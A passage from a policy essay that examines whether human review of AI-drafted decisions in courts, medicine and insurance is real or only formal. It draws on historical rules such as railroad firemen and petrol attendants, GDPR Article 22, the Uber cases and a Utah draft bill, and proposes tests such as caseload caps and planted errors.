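Suppose, for example, that a drafting system misses the tenant's counterclaim in one case out of 200, and each of a court's 50 judges decides 300 tenancy cases a year. A judge who catches every error would see only one or two a year, and they would look like isolated slips. The whole court would see 75, enough for someone who collects them to recognise a fault in the system and demand a correction.

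An oversight body under the justice ministry, however, could threaten judicial independence more than the software does, because whoever adjusts a drafting system can shift the outcome of thousands of cases without instructing any judge. A body run by judges would avoid some of this risk. Neither kind of body can tell whether the draft in a particular case is right, so someone still has to read the case file.

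### Arbitration by consent

In arbitration, the parties choose a private person to decide their dispute, and the arbitrator's power comes from their agreement. They can therefore accept procedures that a court couldn't impose. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, the largest arbitration provider in the United States, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that parties argue entirely on paper. It developed the system using more than 1,500 past construction awards.

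Both sides must opt in. The AI summarises each side's claims, and the parties can correct the summary. The AI then weighs the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the award. The association planned to extend the service to other kinds of dispute in 2026.

Letting the parties correct the summary is a useful safeguard, and most of the reviewers described so far don't have it. The patient with the MRI request never saw the summary that left out the physiotherapy letter, but would have noticed the omission at once. Courts could add this step without changing who decides the case.

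Consent to AI in arbitration has limits. France's code of civil procedure allows only natural persons to be arbitrators, so parties there could accept a draft written by AI but not an AI arbitrator. Consent also means less when a company writes it into the terms of a phone contract than when two building firms give it after a dispute has begun. And it doesn't cover an arbitrator who uses AI without asking the parties. Charlotin's database records that a Québec court annulled an award in April 2026 because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist.

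### Whether a judge who signs an AI draft has decided the case

Judges signed other people's drafts long before AI. Law clerks write many American opinions, and some trial judges copy the winning side's proposed findings word for word. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticised the copying but held that the findings are still the court's own and that appeal courts must defer to them as usual. By that reasoning, a judge who signs an AI draft has decided the case, no matter how little of the work they did.

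AI errors can also get into judges' rulings. In 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained errors after their staff had used AI to help prepare them. In May 2026 Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order. According to Charlotin, both the prosecutor and the judge in that case had relied on invented or misdescribed precedents.

Colombia's Constitutional Court applied a stricter test in 2024. A judge in Cartagena had asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child's insurer could charge for therapy, and had included the answers in the ruling. The court found that AI had not replaced the judge, because the judge had reached and reasoned the decision before asking. The court would presumably have found this harder to conclude if the judge had asked first. The Commission's exemption for tools that check a finished draft also depends on the person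 doing the work first.

Judges, unlike the insurer's doctor, must also publish reasons. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a court must answer the arguments that could change the outcome, though not every argument. In *Helle v. Finland* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights held that a court may adopt a lower court's reasons but must address the essential issues itself, not merely endorse the earlier findings. A judge who signs an AI draft without reading the file would seem to fail this test.

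This is hard to prove. The losing party can see whether the judgment answers their main argument and can appeal if it doesn't, a check most patients don't have. But the duty applies only to the text, not to the thinking behind it. An AI can answer every argument a party makes, including those an overworked judge would have skipped, so AI-drafted judgments may satisfy the duty better than human ones. An AI can also write an equally fluent judgment for the other side, so a judge who sees only one draft may mistake good writing for a strong case.

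A judge who asked the AI for a draft ruling for each side would have to choose between them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams that chose between two AI answers did better than the AI alone, although those answers were produced independently, not written to support opposite outcomes. A court could also follow the Colombian sequence and require judges to record an outcome, with a sentence or two of reasons, before they open any draft. If a case takes two hours to read and two to write up, the judge would still do the reading but save most of the writing time. The court would give up roughly half of the time the software could save, but it would have a dated note of what the judge thought before reading any AI draft.

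## Earlier rules that kept a person in an automated job

Rules that keep a person in a job after a machine or a cheaper worker can do it are much older than AI. The American rules on firemen on diesel locomotives, doctors who supervise nurses, and petrol station attendants are old enough to show what happens to such rules over time.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On a steam locomotive, the fireman shovelled coal and tended the fire while the engineer drove, but a diesel has no fire to tend. *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 208* (1985), by a panel that President Reagan appointed when a strike threatened, traces how the job survived. In 1937 the firemen's union got most railroads to agree to put a fireman on nearly every diesel. By the railroads' count, they had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives at the time, so the promise cost them very little. By about 1960 diesels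 had replaced steam, so the promise covered the whole industry.

The unions said firemen still kept a lookout, passed signals, made repairs on the move and took over if the engineer fell ill. The railroads replied that other crew members could do all this on freight trains, and called the rule "featherbedding", meaning paid work that nobody needs. In 1962 a presidential commission agreed with the railroads after 13 months of study. A year later Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration, the first it had imposed in peacetime, according to Time.

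The arbitrators found that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on freight and yard diesels were unnecessary. They found no evidence that the firemen's work was useless, though, and wanted to keep firemen on yard engines that lacked a working dead-man control, a device that stops the train if the engineer collapses. Their award let the railroads cut up to 90% of the jobs, but firemen with more than ten years' service could stay. Those with two to ten years could stay or move to a comparable job with earnings guaranteed for five years. Most of the newest got severance pay. About 18,000 firemen left in two years.

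The cuts stopped when the award expired. About 5,000 firemen's jobs remained in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. By then the union defended the jobs largely by arguing that engineers were recruited from among the firemen, which resembles the worry about trainee lawyers and radiologists. A 1972 agreement had already set up formal training for firemen to become engineers, but it did not require a fireman on any particular freight or yard job.

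Presidential Emergency Board No. 208 concluded that firemen's duties had disappeared by 1960. It recommended that the railroads stop replacing firemen who left and recruit future engineers from the rest of the train crew. The two sides settled on roughly those terms that October. The job had lasted about 25 years after its main duties disappeared, and its role in training engineers moved to another job.

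#### State laws and referendums

Many states also had "full-crew" laws. Arkansas's 1907 law required six people, including a fireman, on longer freight trains. A trial judge struck it down after finding that the extra crew made no substantial difference to safety. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision, reasoning that the evidence conflicted and that legislators, not judges, should decide how much to pay for safety. The railroads' only cost figure was $7.6 million a year in wages, and they admitted that the net cost was lower.

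Voters ended most of these laws. They approved measures against them in California, Arizona and North Dakota in 1964 and in Washington in 1966. Arkansas voters rejected repeal in 1958 and again in 1970, by 54% to 46%, then approved it with 63% in 1972, according to Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Full Railroad Crew Laws, Initiated Act 1 (1972)*. The 1972 measure protected current employees' jobs and earnings, as North Dakota's had, but Ballotpedia's description of the 1970 measure mentions no such protection. That difference may explain part of the swing, as may the national union's signing of the 1972 agreement four months before the vote.

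#### The dispute over two-person crews

Train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to an engineer and a conductor in the 1990s. Some railroads now want one-person crews. In 2013 a train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019 because accident data did not show that one-person trains were less safe. It adopted a two-person rule in 2024.

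*Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, sets out the exceptions to the two-person crew rule. A large railroad may run one-person trains if it submits a risk assessment and the agency finds the plan at least as safe as a two-person crew. Many small railroads need only notify the agency. One-person trains need an alerter, which serves the same purpose as the dead-man control of 1963. It sounds an alarm and then brakes the train if the engineer stops responding.

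Between 2019 and 2024, the burden of proof changed more than the evidence did. There is little data on one-person trains, so whichever side has to prove its case will usually lose. In 1963, an emergency board wanted the union to prove that a fireman was needed, whereas the 2024 rule requires large railroads to prove that a conductor is not needed.

The court upheld the rule in August 2026 by two votes to one. Judge Elizabeth Branch, dissenting, would have struck it down because the agency had not adequately explained its change of position or considered the cost (FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*). The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Full Crew Railroad Regulation 2-1* argues that the rule will deter safer technology. That seems less likely because the rule allows exemptions, but it could happen if the regulator is slow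 or reluctant to grant them.

Some states have also brought back crew requirements after repealing them. Californians and Arizonans voted against crew laws in 1964, but both states have since required minimum crews (Progressive Railroading). In 2020, Washington repealed what was left of its 1966 measure and set a two-person minimum.

### Doctors who supervise nurses

Nurse anaesthetists are nurses with advanced training who give anaesthetics. Medicare requires hospitals to have them supervised by whoever is operating or by an immediately available anaesthesiologist, a doctor who specialises in anaesthesia. The Clinton administration issued a rule abolishing this requirement in January 2001. The Bush administration suspended the rule before it took effect and replaced it that November with an opt-out. A governor can now exempt a state's hospitals by writing to Medicare after consulting the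 state's medical and nursing boards. Iowa opted out first, and about half of the states have followed, some only for rural hospitals.

The pressure came more from nurse anaesthetists, who cost less than anaesthesiologists, than from machines, though better monitors contributed. The Institute of Medicine estimated in 1999 that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from about two in 10,000 patients in the early 1980s to one in 200,000 or fewer. Anaesthesiologists argued that their much longer training still mattered in rare emergencies. Nurse anaesthetists replied that they already worked alone in many rural hospitals.

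The supervision required varied widely. A surgeon with little training in anaesthesia could supervise while operating. Anaesthesiologists could direct up to four cases at once and bill Medicare for each if they were present for the critical parts. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions of Anesthetics*, used a year of one hospital's records to test whether this was feasible. If each anaesthesiologist had covered two rooms, at least one would have missed a critical part on 35% of days. With three rooms, this would have happened on 99% of days, mostly because the first operations start at the same time.

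Studies of patients haven't settled whether supervision saves lives. *Anesthesiologist Direction and Patient Outcomes* (Silber et al., 2000) found 2.5 more deaths per 1,000 among Medicare surgical patients in Pennsylvania when no anaesthesiologist directed their care. That difference is about 500 times the estimated death rate from anaesthesia itself, so much of it probably reflects differences between patients or hospitals, though anaesthesiologists may also rescue patients from other complications.

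Dulisse and Cromwell (2010), in *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision by Physicians*, compared states before and after they opted out of requiring physician supervision and found no increase in deaths or complications. The nurse anaesthetists' association paid for the study. Anaesthesia is so safe that one would expect only two or three deaths from it in the roughly 481,000 hospital stays studied, so the study could rule out a large increase in harm but not a small benefit from supervision.

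Opting out of the federal supervision rule may also have changed little. *The Effect of "Opt-Out" Regulation on Access to Surgical Care for Urgent Cases in the United States* (Sun, Dexter and Miller, 2016) found no improvement in access, though Miller worked for the anaesthesiologists' society. Hospitals may have kept their own supervision rules, or the federal rule may have required so little that dropping it made no practical difference.

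Nurse practitioners, who diagnose and prescribe, needed a written agreement with a doctor in most states. Tennessee's rules, for example, have required the doctor to review at least 20% of the nurse's charts every 30 days, after the patients had gone home. This after-the-fact review resembles the later phases of Utah's prescription pilots. In some states nurses have paid doctors thousands of dollars a year for these agreements, which gives doctors a reason to sign them but no reason to read more charts.

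More than half of US states now let nurse practitioners work without an agreement with a doctor, often after a period of supervised practice. Mundinger and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 1,316 patients to doctors or to nurse practitioners with the same authority, and found their health about equal six months later. *Nurse Practitioner Independence, Health Care Utilization, and Health Outcomes* (Traczynski and Udalova, 2018) found that states had more routine check-ups and fewer avoidable emergency visits after dropping the agreements. The patients in these studies mostly had everyday complaints, so the results provide little evidence about harder cases.

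In 2016 the Department of Veterans Affairs let nurse practitioners in its hospitals work without a doctor's supervision. It left out nurse anaesthetists, saying it had no comparable shortage of anaesthesia care. Anaesthesiologists had campaigned hard against including them.

### Petrol station attendants

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949, after a station owner named Irving Reingold had used it to undercut competitors. The state's supreme court upheld the ban two years later as a safety measure. Oregon passed its own ban in 1951. Its statute eventually listed more than a dozen reasons, including fire, slipping on wet ground, children left alone in cars, and youth unemployment.

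Pumps that a cashier could switch on from indoors, and later card readers, made attendants unnecessary in other states. By the 1990s nearly every state except Oregon and New Jersey allowed self-service, and no wave of fires had followed. In those two states, attendants went on pumping petrol. Unlike many supervising doctors, they did the work the rule reserved for them, and every customer could see them do it.

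Oregon voters rejected self-service gas in 1982. The state later allowed it at night in sparsely populated counties, then at all hours there from 2018, and briefly statewide during the pandemic. Station owners said they couldn't hire enough attendants. In August 2023 Oregon ended the general ban, but in its more populous counties a station can make only half of its pumps self-service and must charge the same price at both kinds of pump. The law therefore still protects some attendants' jobs.

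New Jersey's station owners cited the same shortage in 2022, but a bill to allow self-service failed. In a Rutgers-Eagleton poll that year, 73% of residents preferred having someone else pump their petrol. Economists have generally estimated that the bans add a few cents a gallon to the price.

### What decided how the rules ended

| Rule | What the person did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Firemen on diesels, 1937–1985 | Lookout, relief and minor repairs, then training as an engineer | Ended as people left |
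| Two-person train crews, 2024 | The conductor runs the crew and handles problems | In force, with exceptions for railroads that show equal safety |
| Supervision of nurse anaesthetists | Varied from close direction to a surgeon's presence | In force except where a governor opts out |
| Doctors' agreements with nurse practitioners | Often reviewed a sample of charts | Repealed in more than half of the states |
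| Oregon's self-service ban, 1951–2023 | Pumped petrol | Replaced by a rule that keeps attendants at half of the pumps in larger counties |
| New Jersey's self-service ban, since 1949 | Pumps petrol | In force |

Rules requiring firemen on trains and Oregon's original ban on self-service petrol survived for years mainly as job protection. New Jersey's ban still does, and residents also like the service. Supervision of nurses is the clearest case of a rule that stayed on the books while the supervision itself dwindled. The rule required a relationship between two professionals, so supervision could shrink to reviewing a few charts a month without anyone breaking it. The petrol bans required a specific act, so a station that skipped it broke the law.

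Evidence that a rule was unnecessary did little to end it. Five official bodies found against keeping locomotive firemen between 1962 and 1985, and New Jersey's legislators could see how self-service filling stations worked in every other state. A visible accident does more to win support for a rule, even when it is weak evidence that the rule is needed. Reuters links the rule requiring two-person train crews to labour's campaign after the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, but that train had three people on board.

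Some rules lasted longer because organised groups defended them. In 1985 every other group in the union accepted a deal that would have sent the firemen's question to arbitration, but the firemen's committees rejected it by 46 votes to 43, which blocked it because each craft had a veto. The anaesthesiologists likewise kept a rule that family doctors lost in many states. The attendants had little organisation, but New Jersey's rule has lasted longest because its customers defend it.

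Who pays for a rule also matters. Full-crew laws cost a few large railroads millions of dollars a year, so the railroads fought them in court and at the ballot box for decades. Drivers who pay a few cents more per gallon have no comparable reason to fight. The cost of requiring a lawyer or doctor falls partly on AI companies, insurers and hospitals that can afford to lobby, so the opponents of the clauses on AI are more like the railroads.

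Worker shortages seem to be the best predictor of when legislators relax a rule, because a rule that otherwise adds a small cost can then close a petrol station or leave a town without a clinic. Oregon relaxed its petrol rule first in rural areas, and governors who opted out of the anaesthesia rule often cited rural hospitals. Railway firemen were not scarce, and the rule protecting their jobs ended only when they got severance pay or could stay until they left. These patterns are tentative because they come from a few well-known disputes, which leave out rules that disappeared without a fight.

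### Where the comparison fails

A reviewer of AI drafts signs off on a judgement, sometimes one that the system makes better than the reviewer does. Firemen did not have to vouch for the diesel engine, and attendants do not certify that the pump has measured correctly. The closest earlier case is doctors supervising nurses, but the doctors had more training, so they could at least in principle catch mistakes that a nurse could not. The nurses were also licensed and could lose their own careers over an error.

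The old rules also tied the number of jobs to the volume of work. Twice as many trains needed twice as many firemen, and a busy station needed more attendants. A doctor who must approve each decision can approve them faster when there are more of them, so a final-decision clause will probably protect fewer jobs than these rules did.

The larger difference is the pace of change. A diesel locomotive needed a fireman no more in 1985 than in 1960, and a petrol pump is about as easy to use now as it was in 1990, so a finding from 1962 was still good evidence in 1985. The presidential commission on railroads held 96 days of hearings and took more than a year to report. If a commission studied AI drafting in the same way, most lawyers would have replaced the system it studied by the time it published its findings.

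## How a rule can tell real review from formal review

Rules on nurse practitioners required an agreement with a doctor, and in some states the doctor's part shrank to reading a few charts a month. A legislature that wants more than this has to define review in terms a court or regulator can check. EU data protection law has needed such a definition since 2018. Its limits on automated decisions stop applying once a person is really involved, which gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little.

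### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Refusing a loan or cutting off someone's income counts. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, a statute authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

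Europe's data protection authorities anticipated that companies would exploit the word "solely". Their joint 2017 guidelines require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. By that standard, the insurer's doctor who saw only a summary of the MRI patient's records didn't review the case.

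In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a bank loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain how the score was calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

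This test covers the bank clerk who never departs from the score. It might also cover a careful doctor who reads every file and agrees with a very good AI 99% of the time, since the outcome depends on the AI in both cases. The Court didn't have to distinguish between the two. As AI improves, careful reviewers will disagree with it less often, so more of them will be hard to tell from the clerk.

#### What the Amsterdam court looked at

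In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's employees had really reviewed its software's findings. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which its software had flagged using dozens of rules. Uber argued that two employees had made the final decision and that its protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, the court found that software alone had decided against three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account.

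WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber could not show that its risk team's work was much more than symbolic. The court also had no example of a case in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and the driver's answers had settled the matter. So the company had to prove that the review was real, and its written protocol wasn't enough. Whether the reviewer interviewed the person is a fairly good test, because an interview can bring in a fact that the software lacks. The MRI patient, for example, would have mentioned the six weeks of physiotherapy. But an employer could pass this test by phoning everybody for three minutes without changing any decisions.

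Enforcement has been slow but expensive. In October 2023 a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not giving drivers information that the appeal court had told it to provide, according to ADCU, a drivers' union. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over suspensions and deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, attributes the fine to a complete absence of human intervention. Uber will appeal, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), and Euronext reports that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations. Because the regulator found no reviewer at all, the case doesn't show whether token review would be enough. Adding a reviewer looks cheap next to a fine that size, so courts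 will probably see more cases like the one in Amsterdam.

#### Attempts to change the article

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The change would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even where a person could make it. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of the member states' first compromise left out the change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and talks with the European Parliament can start once Parliament agrees its own (White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

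Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which covered automated decisions. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and permits such decisions, with safeguards, unless they use sensitive data such as health records.

### Utah's draft of November 2026

The most detailed definition of review so far is in a draft that Utah's AI office posted with Representative Dave Shallenberger on 24 November 2026, for the legislature's 2027 session. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office has asked for comments. This account follows Nonalgorithmic.

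The draft sorts clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. An assistive system may write notes or suggest a diagnosis but takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision". A directive system acts under a written protocol, and a provider reviews its actions later. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a sandbox agreement like Doctronic's.

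To count as meaningful, a review has to take place before the patient receives the output. A licensed provider must assess that output for that patient, with the authority to change or reject it. The draft rules out five practices:

- reviewing only a sample of cases;
- reviewing a case once the patient already has the result;
- making sure that the software ran or the paperwork is complete, and nothing more;
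- treating a clinician's silence as approval;
- review by a clinician with too many cases, or with too little time or information, to judge each output properly.

Utah's pilots would no longer meet this definition after their first phase, when doctors would check prescriptions only afterwards or check only a sample. The pilots could continue under a sandbox agreement, but the state could hardly keep describing a physician's approval of a protocol as approval of every refill.

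The last practice on the list matters most because it makes the classification depend on working conditions. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that suggests readings of scans, then assigns each radiologist 400 scans a day. A patient's lawyer could argue that nobody reviewed the scans meaningfully, so the hospital was running an autonomous system without the required agreement. The hospital would reply that the radiologist made an affirmative decision each time, which seems to be all the assistive class requires. The draft does not resolve this conflict and gives no number for "too many" or "too little". Legislators could settle it by adding "meaningful review" to the definition of an assistive system.

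#### Who pays when the output was wrong

The liability terms give hospitals some reason to care about this. Using AI, or not using it, would not by itself breach the standard of care. A clinician who acts on a wrong output is presumed to have met the standard if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient can rebut this by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught it. The presumption doesn't protect the developer or the hospital, including for how they chose, configured or monitored the system.

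If a treating doctor relied on a summary that left out a crucial letter, the hospital that set up the screen would probably be liable instead of the doctor. This puts liability on the party that can change the screen. However, if the system links to the full records, a jury might decide that it had shown the error, and the doctor would again be liable for forty pages they were given no time to read.

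When a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, a patient can sue whoever controls the system for malpractice, just as they could sue a provider. That includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system, and the patient can recover the full amount from any of them. A sandbox agreement could not waive malpractice liability.

Hospitals would also have to record, for each AI tool, its version and class, the patients it is used on, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review that output, and who is told and who is liable when the tool fails. They couldn't make anyone's employment depend on using an AI tool. The state would enforce these duties through the hospital's licence.

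The draft deals less well with the reviewer's motives. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise problems, control over one's own state (not being exhausted, for example), and the intention to do the job properly. Utah's definition covers power and knowledge, and its workload test touches on exhaustion. The definition would not stop an employer from paying reviewers by the case or sending them scorecards, as Cigna did.

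### Tests a regulator could run

A regulator applying a definition like Utah's needs something to measure. Each available measure catches some kinds of empty review, but employers can get around all of them to some extent.

#### Limits on pace

American law caps the number of cervical smears a technician may examine for signs of cancer. Congress tightened the rules in 1988, after newspapers reported that technicians at some laboratories rushed through slides and missed cancers. A technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, or nearly five minutes a slide. Regulators chose to adjust the cap for software by counting each slide as half when an approved device selects the areas to look at, which raises the limit to 200.

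In the staffing example, a cap also sets a minimum number of reviewers. A service with 100,000 cases a year needs about two reviewers at 30 cases an hour and about ten at six an hour. Employers could get around the cap by redefining a case, for instance by counting a batch of fifty refusals as one review. They could also have reviewers hold several jobs, which is why the slide limit covers a technician's work across all laboratories.

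A minimum time per case is easier to evade, because a reviewer can open a file and look at their phone. It may also waste attention. Faas and colleagues gave a dozen computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases. A total time budget that reviewers can divide as they see fit would suit these approaches better than a fixed minimum. Time logs are still worth keeping as evidence because a reviewer would find it hard to explain spending 1.2 seconds per refusal, although a log of two minutes doesn't show whether the review was real.

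#### Checks on judgement

A rule could require reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's. A regulator could then compare the two and detect a reviewer who enters "normal" for every scan and then copies the AI. But this takes most of the time that AI would save, and it can make results worse. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The requirement should probably apply to decisions where the reviewer has information the AI lacks, and to a random sample of other decisions.

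Planted errors measure directly whether a reviewer notices mistakes. Airports have used them for years, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. They also seem to help people stay alert. Jeremy Wolfe's experiments established that people miss rare targets. He and his colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets, and feedback, kept performance up when targets became rare again. Employers could cheat by planting obvious errors, such as a wrong body part, and reviewers may learn to recognise a small stock of fakes. An outside body should therefore write the errors, ideally from mistakes the system has made. They should include omissions, such as the missing letter, because these are the hardest to see.

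Auditing how often reviewers override the AI is cheaper but needs a lot of data. If a reviewer handles 48,000 cases a year, the AI is wrong in 0.1% of them, and the reviewer catches two-thirds of those errors, the reviewer would make about 32 justified overrides a year, or fewer than three a month. By chance alone, about 7% of months would have none. A year without any would be strong evidence that the review was only formal, if the auditor knew the AI's error rate. But employers who know that auditors check the override rate can ask reviewers for a few overrides on trivial points. The rate is useful mainly for choosing which reviewers to examine more closely.

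#### Checks on results and on the whole process

A rule can require organizations to publish outcomes, which can show where review fails without anyone having to check how reviewers work. The health research group KFF found that in 2023 patients in private Medicare plans appealed only about 12% of refusals of advance approval for treatment, and won more than 80% of those appeals at least in part. Since March 2026, federal rules have required many American insurers to publish such figures. But an insurer can improve its numbers by quickly giving in to anyone who complains, or by making it hard to complain. In a law firm or a school, the right answer may never become known, so outcomes may not reveal poor review.

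Other proposals would change what a licence certifies. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that licences certify scarce human judgement, which AI now produces cheaply, and that licensing law has no way to describe an approval whose substance came from a machine. Lovén suggests credentials for particular AI-assisted workflows, strict liability for whoever signs, and audits of the workflow. The credentials are modelled on aviation, where a pilot needs a type rating for each kind of large aircraft as well as a licence.

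A hospital could apply this by testing a radiologist on one AI system, including scans on which that system fails. People who read cervical smears already take an annual slide test. A nurse or paralegal who passes could also earn this narrow credential, which is one reason to expect the professions to oppose it. The credential wouldn't ensure that its holders had enough time or practice, though. For example, the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed, were all qualified on that type of aircraft.

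An audit of the workflow would cover the caseload, what the reviewer sees, the results on planted errors and a sample of cases that someone redoes from scratch. This is the most complete test and the most expensive, and its usefulness depends on who has to undergo it. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but only of tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. An employer can claim real human review and avoid the audit by deciding that its recruiters have enough discretion. A law on professional work would therefore need to require audits of anyone who relies on a human reviewer to comply.

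Formal review seems hardest to pass off as real when a rule caps reviewers' caseloads, requires that they be shown the original records, and has an outside body plant errors for them to find. The cap and the records give reviewers the time and information to catch errors, and the planted errors test whether they do.

### Three clauses under Utah's test

Most existing clauses lack such tests. Comparing three clauses from earlier sections with Utah's five excluded practices shows which purely formal reviews each clause would already forbid.

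| Practice | Italy, Article 7: medical decisions | Illinois: treatment plans drafted by AI | Arizona HB 2175: insurers' refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking only a sample | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Checking after the output takes effect | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Confirming only that the system ran | Unclear | Probably a breach | Breach |
| Output proceeds unless the reviewer objects | Unclear | Breach | Breach |
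| Reviewer lacks time or information | No breach | No breach | Arguably a breach, hard to prove |

Italy's clause, Article 7, leaves the decision to the doctor without describing what deciding involves, so a hospital could claim that a doctor who let a recommendation stand had decided. But Article 22 of the GDPR also applies in Italian hospitals. A patient could argue that a doctor who approved everything on a screen was only a token reviewer, and that the decision was therefore legally solely automated. The GDPR allows such decisions with health data only on narrow grounds. The hospital would then have to explain how the doctor influenced the result, as Uber had to. In practice, Article 22 may protect Italian patients from approval without real review more than Article 7 does.

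Illinois requires the therapist to review and approve an AI-drafted treatment plan but doesn't define "review". Its ban on AI conversation with clients doesn't need that definition, because the regulator only has to establish whether a client was talking to an AI. Arizona comes closest to Utah's standard by requiring individual review and independent medical judgement. A doctor who takes twenty seconds per refusal would struggle to defend those reviews if the regulator asked for the logs, but the wording doesn't stop an insurer from showing the doctor only the AI's summary.

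### Whether oversight duties do harm

Ben Green, a researcher on public policy and algorithms, doubts that better definitions would fix these rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require, because they can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green also argued that requiring human oversight makes it easier to adopt doubtful systems, since an agency can answer every objection by pointing to the person in charge, who then takes the blame.

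Green proposes that institutions justify an algorithm before anyone uses it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need approval before going ahead.

Utah's sandbox partly matches Green's proposal. Companies can propose safety benchmarks, but the state has to approve them, and outside evaluators will vet new proposals, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. At one stage, the office tries to break the product itself, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. The sandbox falls short on publicity, because the medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the launch.

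One reply is that approval can fail in the same way as review. A committee with 40 proposals waiting may approve them without examining them properly, and the company's next update may change the system the committee approved. A second is that refusing a system leaves people with the existing service, which may be worse. The Los Angeles court staff let defective claims through without using AI. A third is that Green's evidence comes from older systems and from people who had little to check the output against. Law students in the default judgment experiment caught most of the AI's errors because it quoted the passages it relied on.

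That experiment fits Green's proposal well, since an agency would have to produce this kind of evidence. The criticism holds against clauses that require a person without requiring proof that the person can help, as nearly all the clauses here do. It is a weaker reason to drop review altogether, because approval before use can establish how often a system fails, but somebody still has to deal with the patient whose letter it overlooked.

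*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) offers a way to narrow the disagreement. It distinguishes nine purposes a person might serve, including correcting errors, taking over in a breakdown, taking responsibility, slowing the process down and treating the affected person with dignity. Green's criticism mostly concerns correcting errors. A legislature that names the purpose can ask whether the arrangement serves it.

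### Reasons for a person that accuracy doesn't touch

Some people would want a human to decide even if the AI were always right. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq concludes that the law generally shouldn't recognise that wish. He argues that machines can be more accurate than people. Officials often decide without a hearing, and software could take evidence from the person concerned. People also often find their reasons after they have decided, so the reasons they give aren't reliably transparent either. Huq would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one that meets standards of accuracy, fairness and due process.

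Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that those who judge others in a democracy should be people who could themselves be judged, a requirement that no amount of calibration can meet. A judge who sends someone to prison knows what prison would mean to them and could, in principle, end up there too. This argument is persuasive for punishment, which expresses blame on behalf of a community, but much less so for a disputed parking charge.

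Legitimacy depends partly on what people accept, which researchers can test. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that Americans rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand. The gap also seemed to come more from a belief that the human would be more accurate and thorough than from concern for dignity. If so, this reason for keeping human judges will partly weaken as people see AI doing well. But answers about a hypothetical case may not predict how someone feels after losing custody of a child.

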